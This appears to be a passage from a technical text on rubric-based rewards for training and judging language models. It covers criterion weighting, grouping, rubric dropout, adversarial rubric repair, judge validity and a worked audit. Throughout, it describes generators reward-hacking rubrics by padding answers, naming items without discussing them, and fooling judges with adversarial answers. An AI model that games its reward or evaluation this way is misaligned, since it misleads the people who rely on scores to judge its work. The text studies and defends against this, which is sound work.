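The trained model's behaviour fits this account. The share of inclusion criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. As it met more inclusion criteria, its answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to have come mainly from making more claims.

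This evidence is correlational because nobody ran the direct test, which would be to retrain the generator on the same rubrics with more weight on faults. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where fault criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, but the researchers used those rubrics only to grade a model already trained on the lopsided ones. The smaller effect could come from the different questions. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only once in each setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

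### How easy criteria offset a critical one

The weighted sum may also be part of the problem. Suppose a medical rubric gives a weight of 5 to one critical criterion, telling the patient to call an ambulance, and a weight of 2 to each of five easy criteria, such as reminding the patient to rest, for a total of 15.

One answer meets the critical criterion and two easy ones, scoring 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 out of 15. Another omits the ambulance but meets all five easy criteria, scoring 10. If these are the only two answers in the group, training encourages the one without the ambulance, even though the judge made no mistake and the critical criterion has the highest weight.

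Suppose the designer now groups the critical criterion with the two easy ones that the first answer met, and awards the group's 9 points only if an answer meets all three. The first answer still scores 9 out of 15. The second gets nothing for the group and 2 points for each of the other three easy criteria, so it scores 6. The order has reversed, although the criteria, their weights and the judge's verdicts are the same.

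Grouping also changes how much the generator's expected score rises when it improves on a criterion. Suppose it meets the critical criterion 20% of the time and each easy one 90% of the time, independently. With the plain sum, raising the chance of meeting the critical criterion by 10 percentage points adds 0.1 × 5/15, or about 0.033, to the expected score. With the group, it adds 0.1 × 9/15 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.049, because the critical criterion is usually the only one unmet. The same improvement on an easy criterion adds 0.1 × 9/15 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.011, with the group, compared with about 0.013 with the plain sum.

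The offsetting complicates splitting compound criteria into separate requirements, which a designer might do to keep judges from mistakenly giving partial credit. After the split, the generator can earn points for one part without the other, which the compound criterion was supposed to prevent.

### Grouping criteria in practice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested grouping by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. It measured coverage (the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria) and appropriateness (the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training). One of the physicians' criteria, for example, is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A model judge scored both measures, and the results for the trained models are averages over three runs.

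| How the training reward worked | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the plain sum of rubric scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in text. Shorter answers hardly helped. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. The full method, which also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, did slightly better. The failure clause cancels the group's credit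 if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

Grouping, which changes how the verdicts are added up, accounts for about a third of the loss. The lopsided rubrics could explain some of the rest. Removing the failure clauses, which penalize faults, from the full method lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, although this is within the variation between runs.

Implicit aggregation, a simpler method that gives one score for the whole rubric, did as well as the full method in medicine. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as requiring every criterion. The benefit may therefore come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately, and strict groups may not be necessary. In science, though, only the full method helped much, recovering 7.5 points, while grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2.

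None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to 54.1. The full method still adds up scores across groups, so adding material still raises the reward, and its answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Training the model to imitate sample answers from the same dataset, without any rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and roughly matched the full method's coverage. But it lowered the score on a medical examination by 5.7 points, while the full method left that score almost unchanged. A designer who already has good answers has reason to compare the two approaches.

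Letting high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others does little harm when the designer wants breadth. On a benchmark of research questions, the plain sum beat the full method for both model sizes tested. On writing tasks, training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and the researchers don't know why.

A designer can check for offsetting before training by editing finished answers and rescoring them. Across 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the plain-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on such a rubric is likely to make a generator name relevant items without discussing them.

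### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria and weights but ignores a random selection of criteria at each training step. Every answer to a prompt is scored on the same remaining criteria, because scores based on different criteria wouldn't be comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the score only some of the time. An answer that is better in many respects should still score well whichever criteria remain.

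The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to other benchmarks. Claude's scores rose and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed high or kept rising. The table gives Claude's scores for the largest model.

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late average | Science, best | Science, late average |
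|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with all criteria and 16.4 points with about half left out. Peak scores with and without dropout barely differed in medicine and differed by about 2 points in science. A developer who stopped the ordinary science run at its peak would have had a much better model (67.5) than one who used dropout and kept training (57.4 on average). Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

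Dropping too many criteria removes what the generator was supposed to learn from the rubric. In the medical runs with the largest model, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower average late in training than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most also did worse than no remedy, at 27.0 compared with 28.2. Yang and colleagues suggest that this method may concentrate training on the criteria the generator is already learning to exploit.

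Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and in these experiments it further improved Claude's scores for every size of model. The comparisons use one training run per condition, and the researchers call their explanation of why dropout works an intuition.

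### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the generator finds the rubric's weak points. Fan and Yoon train in stages and revise the rubric between them. Their system gives more weight to types of criteria that the generator often fails, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outranking an essential one. A model also rewrites unclear criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts new wording only if it makes the judge agree more with a reference panel on separate answers and a review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

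The judge now also gives three separate scores for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies the requirement, contains the required content and supports that content. Only the lowest score counts, so an answer that omits the content should earn little even if the judge scores the other two generously.

Three models were more accurate on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, when trained with the whole system than with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge. The gains were 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points, and they are persuasive because a program can check the answers without a rubric. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard questions, the gains were 2.46 to 3.19 points.

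But the revised rubric may account for little of the improvement. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, did about as well without any of these additions. With Qwen3-4B on the hard HealthBench questions, ordinary GRPO scored 10.56, Fan and Yoon's system 13.02 and Dr. GRPO 13.28. When the researchers retrained the same original model using only the final version of the rubric, it scored 9.04, barely above its 8.83 before training. That gain is about 5% of the full system's gain. On a benchmark of dental X-rays, the share was about 21%.

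Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters because each one responds to the errors the generator is making at the time. In another test, freezing both the wording and the weights lowered the score by 3.17 points, which supports their explanation. But each result comes from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance. If Fan and Yoon are right, a developer who reuses only the finished rubric would miss most of the benefit.

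### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for a rubric's weak points before the generator exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the user. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. If a second model confirms that the defect is serious, a third revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

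The repaired rubrics identified the preferred answer in pairs from three benchmarks with an average accuracy of 77.09%, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the request. Accuracy reached only 71.69% when the attacking model described possible defects without writing out the bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement didn't come from having many more criteria.

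Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three models on 2,000 requests with rubrics from each method. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though their advantage varied. On a benchmark that adjusts for answer length, the smallest model's win rate rose from 15.62% before training to 18.18% with unrepaired rubrics and 24.34% with repaired ones. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate rose from 39.95% to 41.73% and 42.43%, respectively.

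The researchers call their evidence against reward hacking indirect. The models did well even after the benchmarks adjusted for length and formatting, which are common ways to inflate a score. But the study doesn't report whether the training score and an independent judge's score diverged during training, as they did in the dropout experiment. The repairs also depend on which defects the second model classifies as serious, so a mistaken objection can become a criterion.

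### Handing criteria to a program

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each rubric for questions about images into criteria that a program can check and criteria that require judgement. If an answer has to give the time on a clock, for example, a model extracts the time from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model sees neither the image nor the correct time, so it can't fill in a value that the answer omits.

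They also set an answer's entire score to zero if it fails an essential criterion, so that minor criteria can't make up for the failure. In the ambulance example, the answer that met only the five easy criteria would drop from 10 out of 15 to zero. This is stricter than grouping and depends on the designer labelling the right criteria as essential. Also, if every answer to a prompt scores zero, GRPO has no differences in score to train the generator on.

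Yu and colleagues tested the judge on answers built to deceive it. With the program checking values, the judge gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of answers that never stated a final choice, compared with 15.1% without the program. On adversarial answers, the rates were 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so testing only those would have missed the difference. Even with the program, training could reinforce whatever the wrongly credited adversarial answers had in common.

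With three sets of training data, models trained this way averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models trained by checking only the final answer. A rubric can therefore improve results even when the final answer is checkable. Yu and colleagues report no training run in which a model judged every criterion, so the comparison doesn't show how much the program contributed. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in their judge's training data. That share would be much smaller for a web-design rubric, because a program can find a dead link or measure contrast but can't decide whether a page is original.

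## Testing whether a higher score means better work

A designer changes a generator's prompt, and the average rubric score of its web pages rises from 62 to 78 out of 100. The pages may be better, or the generator may instead have picked up phrases that the judge rewards, or improved only on the qualities that the rubric lists. The score would be the same in each case, so the designer needs other evidence before claiming that the pages have improved.

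### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if measuring again gives about the same result, with the same judge or a different one. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Three judges that rank pages by word count will agree perfectly, but their ranking is not a valid measure of how easy the pages are to use.

Reliability still matters, because a score that is mostly noise cannot measure anything well. It is also much easier to test than validity, since the designer only has to run the judges again. Designers may therefore be tempted to report agreement as if it showed validity too.

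Raw agreement between judges can overstate their reliability, because judges sometimes agree by chance. If two judges each pass 90% of pages at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them, although their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) evaluated 21 judge models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for all of them. Some judges repeated their own verdicts consistently but had a severe position bias, which is possible because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Judges also moved by up to 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another, so a good result on one kind of work is weak evidence of how a judge will do on another.

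Adding judges doesn't help if the scoring method measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that was meant to count false claims by agents working in a team. It counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. The same error appeared when the researchers scored labels from three capable judges in the original way. The amount of miscounting also varied with the treatment being tested, so it biased the comparison instead of just adding noise.

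*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests validity more directly with small edits. A valid judge should change its verdict when an edit alters the quality being judged and keep it otherwise. Human annotators decided which way each edit should move the verdict. Across seven judges and four domains, judges matched for high stability scored 0.945 on keeping their verdicts and only 0.319 on changing them. They tended to detect edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made it more definite, such as changing "may" to "will" in "the pool may close in bad weather". A designer can write a few dozen such pairs of original and edited text for any criterion.

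### Auditing the rubric itself

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, compare rubrics from six sources, all meant for use across many prompts. Four published methods (Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ) derive criteria from human preferences. AgentEval derives them from a description of the task. The sixth method is the researchers' own, and it extracts criteria from pairs of answers between which people have chosen. The audit has four axes:

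- *Structure*: whether each criterion covers one behaviour, avoids contradicting itself, has clear limits, and is concrete enough to judge from the answer. The maximum is 5.
- *Reliability*: whether three judges agree, and whether verdicts survive repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion.
- *Preference fit*: whether a judge with the rubric picks the answer that people preferred. This axis also covers how often the criteria apply and how far they measure different things.
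- *Robustness*: whether an attacking model can earn a high score while violating a criterion's intent. If the criterion asks for evidence, for example, the attacker may add citations that don't support the claims.

The fool rate, which measures robustness, is the share of attacks that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as violations without seeing the score. The table gives averages over four datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

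| Rubric source | Structure | Agreement between judges | Matches human preference | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| PReMISE, as first extracted | 4.21 | 0.53 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
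| PReMISE, selected for preference fit | 3.83 | 0.50 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten against attacks | 4.39 | 0.52 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement between judges but the best preference fit and the lowest fool rate. Its fool rate may be low partly because its criteria are narrow. On one dataset, only 3% of them applied to a typical prompt, so the attacker had few to exploit.

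A rubric can have high agreement and still leave the judge easy to fool. The clearest case is on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. Inverse CAI and AgentEval both had an agreement of 0.81 there, but attacks fooled the judge 68.7% of the time with Inverse CAI's rubric and 29.5% with AgentEval's. A designer who measured only agreement would have missed this difference.

Improving a rubric on one measure had mixed effects on the others. When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria on which preferred answers usually scored higher, preference fit rose by 3.6 points and the fool rate fell by 3.2, but structure and agreement between judges got worse. Rewriting criteria to exclude known exploits lowered the fool rate by 10.4 points and slightly improved structure, while preference fit hardly changed.

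The fool rates are approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers and by majority vote confirmed 16 of the 22 that the verifying model had flagged. The differences in preference fit are also small, and a judge with no rubric did about as well. When Kimi K2.5 gave a direct verdict, its accuracy was 70.3% without a rubric and 70.5% with the best one. These general rubrics therefore added little to the criteria a capable judge already applied.

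### Seven checks on a higher score

Because an audit of the rubric doesn't show whether a particular gain is real, the designer has to have people examine the old and new work, starting with those least connected to the rubric.

In a blind comparison, readers who have not seen the rubric look at an old page and a new one made for the same request. The designer randomizes the order, removes any sign of which is new, and asks which page they would rather use. If the new pages are chosen clearly more than half the time, readers outside the project prefer them. The designer doesn't learn why from the choice alone, and readers can miss faults that take time or special knowledge to find, such as the invented memories in GPT-4's application essays. The readers should resemble the page's intended visitors, since the designer's colleagues may share the designer's taste.

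A model judge without the rubric can make the same comparison on thousands of pairs. Together with the judge that has the rubric, it completes the two-by-two design for separating better work from more favourable grading. But a judge without a rubric isn't neutral, as the conflicting verdicts on models trained with rubrics showed, so when the two judges disagree, the designer should read the pages before deciding which verdict to accept.

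Scores on criteria the generator never saw show whether its work improved beyond what it was told to do. The rubric's designer should choose these criteria at random before the model generates anything. They still come from the same designer, so they cannot show whether anyone else values the result.

A second author who knows the task but hasn't read the first rubric can provide that outside view by writing a second rubric. If the new pages also score higher on that rubric, the gain doesn't depend on one person's list. The two scales may differ, so a rise of 16 points on one and 8 on the other doesn't mean half the gain has disappeared. The designer can divide each gain by the spread of scores under its rubric before comparing them. If the new pages score lower on the second rubric, it may reward different qualities or be a poor rubric, and its author should explain which criteria lowered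 the score.

Recomputing the result over a range of weights takes almost no extra work, because the verdicts already exist. The designer can draw 1,000 sets of weights from the range that reasonable people might choose and count how often the new version scores higher. This would reveal a narrow win like page A's, which depended on the combined weight of design and originality. It cannot reveal a missing criterion or correct a wrong verdict.

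A judge from another model family can reveal self-preference and interpretations of the criteria specific to one family. In Roy and colleagues' tests, the rubrics selected for preference fit reached 68.6% accuracy when DeepSeek-V3 gave direct verdicts, higher than rubrics from any other source. When Qwen3-32B gave the verdicts, the same rubrics reached 65.8%, behind three other sources and slightly below Qwen3-32B with no rubric. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) proposes measuring how far judges' errors correlate and how much a jury improves on its individual members. A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Checking for shared mistakes requires some cases with trustworthy labels, because judges can agree for the same wrong reason.

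For a loop or a training run, the designer should also save early, middle and final versions and have readers compare them without knowing which is which. Suppose the average score rises from 62 to 72 to 78. Readers prefer the middle version to the early one 65% of the time, but the final version to the middle one only 45% of the time. With enough comparisons, this would suggest that readers saw no improvement from the last 6 points. The same may have happened when Rajasekaran preferred a page from the middle of a run. If the designer picks the favourite from many saved versions, new readers should confirm the choice, because comparisons are noisy and the favourite wins partly by luck.

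### Rubric scores against direct comparison

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubric scores or direct comparisons better detect a difference in quality that the experimenters had built in. They took 30 legal tasks from a collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to advise a client on what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Each task had its own expert-written rubric, which awarded points for good features and deducted them for faults such as invented material.

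Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the work. Its prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" quality on six dimensions: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. The researchers generated 50 versions at each level for every task, so the intended ranking did not depend on either method of assessment. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two adjacent levels in 69 and 67 of 100 comparisons.

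The assessors were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. On each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces of work with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers who compared the work had therefore not seen that task's rubric, though they had used rubrics on other tasks.

| | Rubric scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
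| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

A single comparison was right only about two-thirds of the time, but pooling many comparisons recovered nearly the whole order because individual errors tended to cancel out. Pooling rubric scores doesn't help if their averages put the levels in the wrong order. Lawyers who scored the same piece of work with the rubric agreed moderately (0.442), so their scores were somewhat reliable, even though they barely reflected the quality that the researchers had built in.

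One reason is that the criteria seldom separated the levels. On individual criteria that awarded points, work from two different levels tied in about three-quarters of comparisons. Deductions mattered less for the lawyers. With deductions removed, excellent work outscored intermediate work on 63% of tasks, up from 57%.

For GPT-5.4, removing the deductions raised that share from 37% to 83%. Excellent work earned more positive points than intermediate work (10.3 against 9.4) but also lost more to deductions (3.0 against 1.9). Removing deductions is an extreme version of the check on weights, and it shows that one judge's ranking depended heavily on how much faults counted.

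All eight model judges followed the intended order more often when they compared work directly than when they used the rubric. GPT-5.4 followed it 59.9% of the time in direct comparisons and 42.7% with the rubric. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0% and 46.5%.

Other rubrics might have captured depth or nuance better than these did. Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six dimensions, usually completeness. Quality also rose and fell on all six dimensions together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When GPT-5.4 judged work of mixed quality, direct comparison kept a similar advantage, but lawyers did not take that test.

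The experiment also did not test using rubrics to diagnose faults. A law firm can learn from a comparison that one memo is better without learning that the other omits a filing deadline. A rubric with an item for the deadline can reveal the omission, even if its total score ranks the two memos wrongly. Testing this use would require checking whether the rubric finds real faults and whether writers who receive its verdicts fix more of them.

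### Readers have biases too

A designer might object that blind readers and rubric-free judges like length and polish, so disagreement with them is no reason to distrust the rubric. *JudgmentBench* supports part of this objection, since the higher-quality work was also longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' original comparisons.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 earlier comparisons. The excellent work stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker work to make it the longer of the two. The lawyers' preference for the excellent work fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

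A simple model splits the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that covers everything else, both in percentage points:

before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the equations gives L = 13.3 and adding them gives Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage, and the lawyers would have chosen the excellent work about 57% of the time if both pieces had been equally long. The 95% interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2. The model also assumes that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts and that the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered.

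Some of L may not be bias, because a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order least, choosing the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less impressed by length or valued something other than the six dimensions, but seven people are too few to tell.

Neither the rubric nor its critics can therefore be treated as the correct standard for judging the other. Their agreement is most informative when their biases differ. If a rubric rewards every extra fact and readers like long pages, both may favour a bloated page, and their agreement would add little evidence that the page is good. The designer can ask readers to compare pages of similar length, or reverse the lengths as Yang and colleagues did. When the work has a definite purpose, it helps more to test how well people can use it.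 The designer can ask visitors to the swimming-pool page to find Sunday's opening time, and record how long they take and whether they get it right.

### A worked audit

Suppose the score that rose from 62 to 78 comes from 100 requests, and the old and new generators each made one page per request. The generators differed only in that the new one's prompt included eight of the rubric's twelve criteria. The designer had picked the other four at random and held them out.

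| | Old pages | New pages |
|---|---|---|
| Eight criteria shown to the generator (80 points) | 50 | 66 |
| Four criteria held out (20 points) | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 62 | 78 |

All 16 extra points came from the criteria that the generator saw, where the pages went from 62.5% of the available points to 82.5%. On the held-out criteria, the pages stayed at 60%, although they had started with about as much room to improve. If the change in the held-out share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the 100 requests, its average has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −4 to 4. That interval allows for a small improvement on the held-out criteria, but not one close to the 20 percentage points gained on the others.

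Next, 100 readers who have not seen the rubric each compare one pair of pages, and 52 choose the new one. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 42% to 62%. The comparison is too small to show whether readers have no preference, slightly prefer the old pages, or prefer the new ones by a margin that the town would care about. The designer would need about 200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and about 780 pairs to have the same chance of detecting one of 55%. If ten readers had judged ten pairs each, the interval would probably be wider, because one reader's choices tend to resemble each other.

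What the 16 points mean also depends on what the eight criteria ask for. If one criterion requires the admission price, adding it makes the page more useful to visitors who need it, even if readers comparing two designs overlook it. The designer should check a sample of the newly credited verdicts by hand to confirm that the prices are there and correct. If the criteria instead concern mood and originality, readers should be able to see any improvement, so their nearly even split is stronger evidence against one.

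At most, we can conclude from these figures that showing the generator eight criteria raised its pages' scores on those criteria, as this judge applies them. The designer found no gain on the four criteria the generator had not seen and did not establish that readers prefer the new pages. The figures therefore don't show whether the generator has become better at web design or whether the new pages are better than the old ones.
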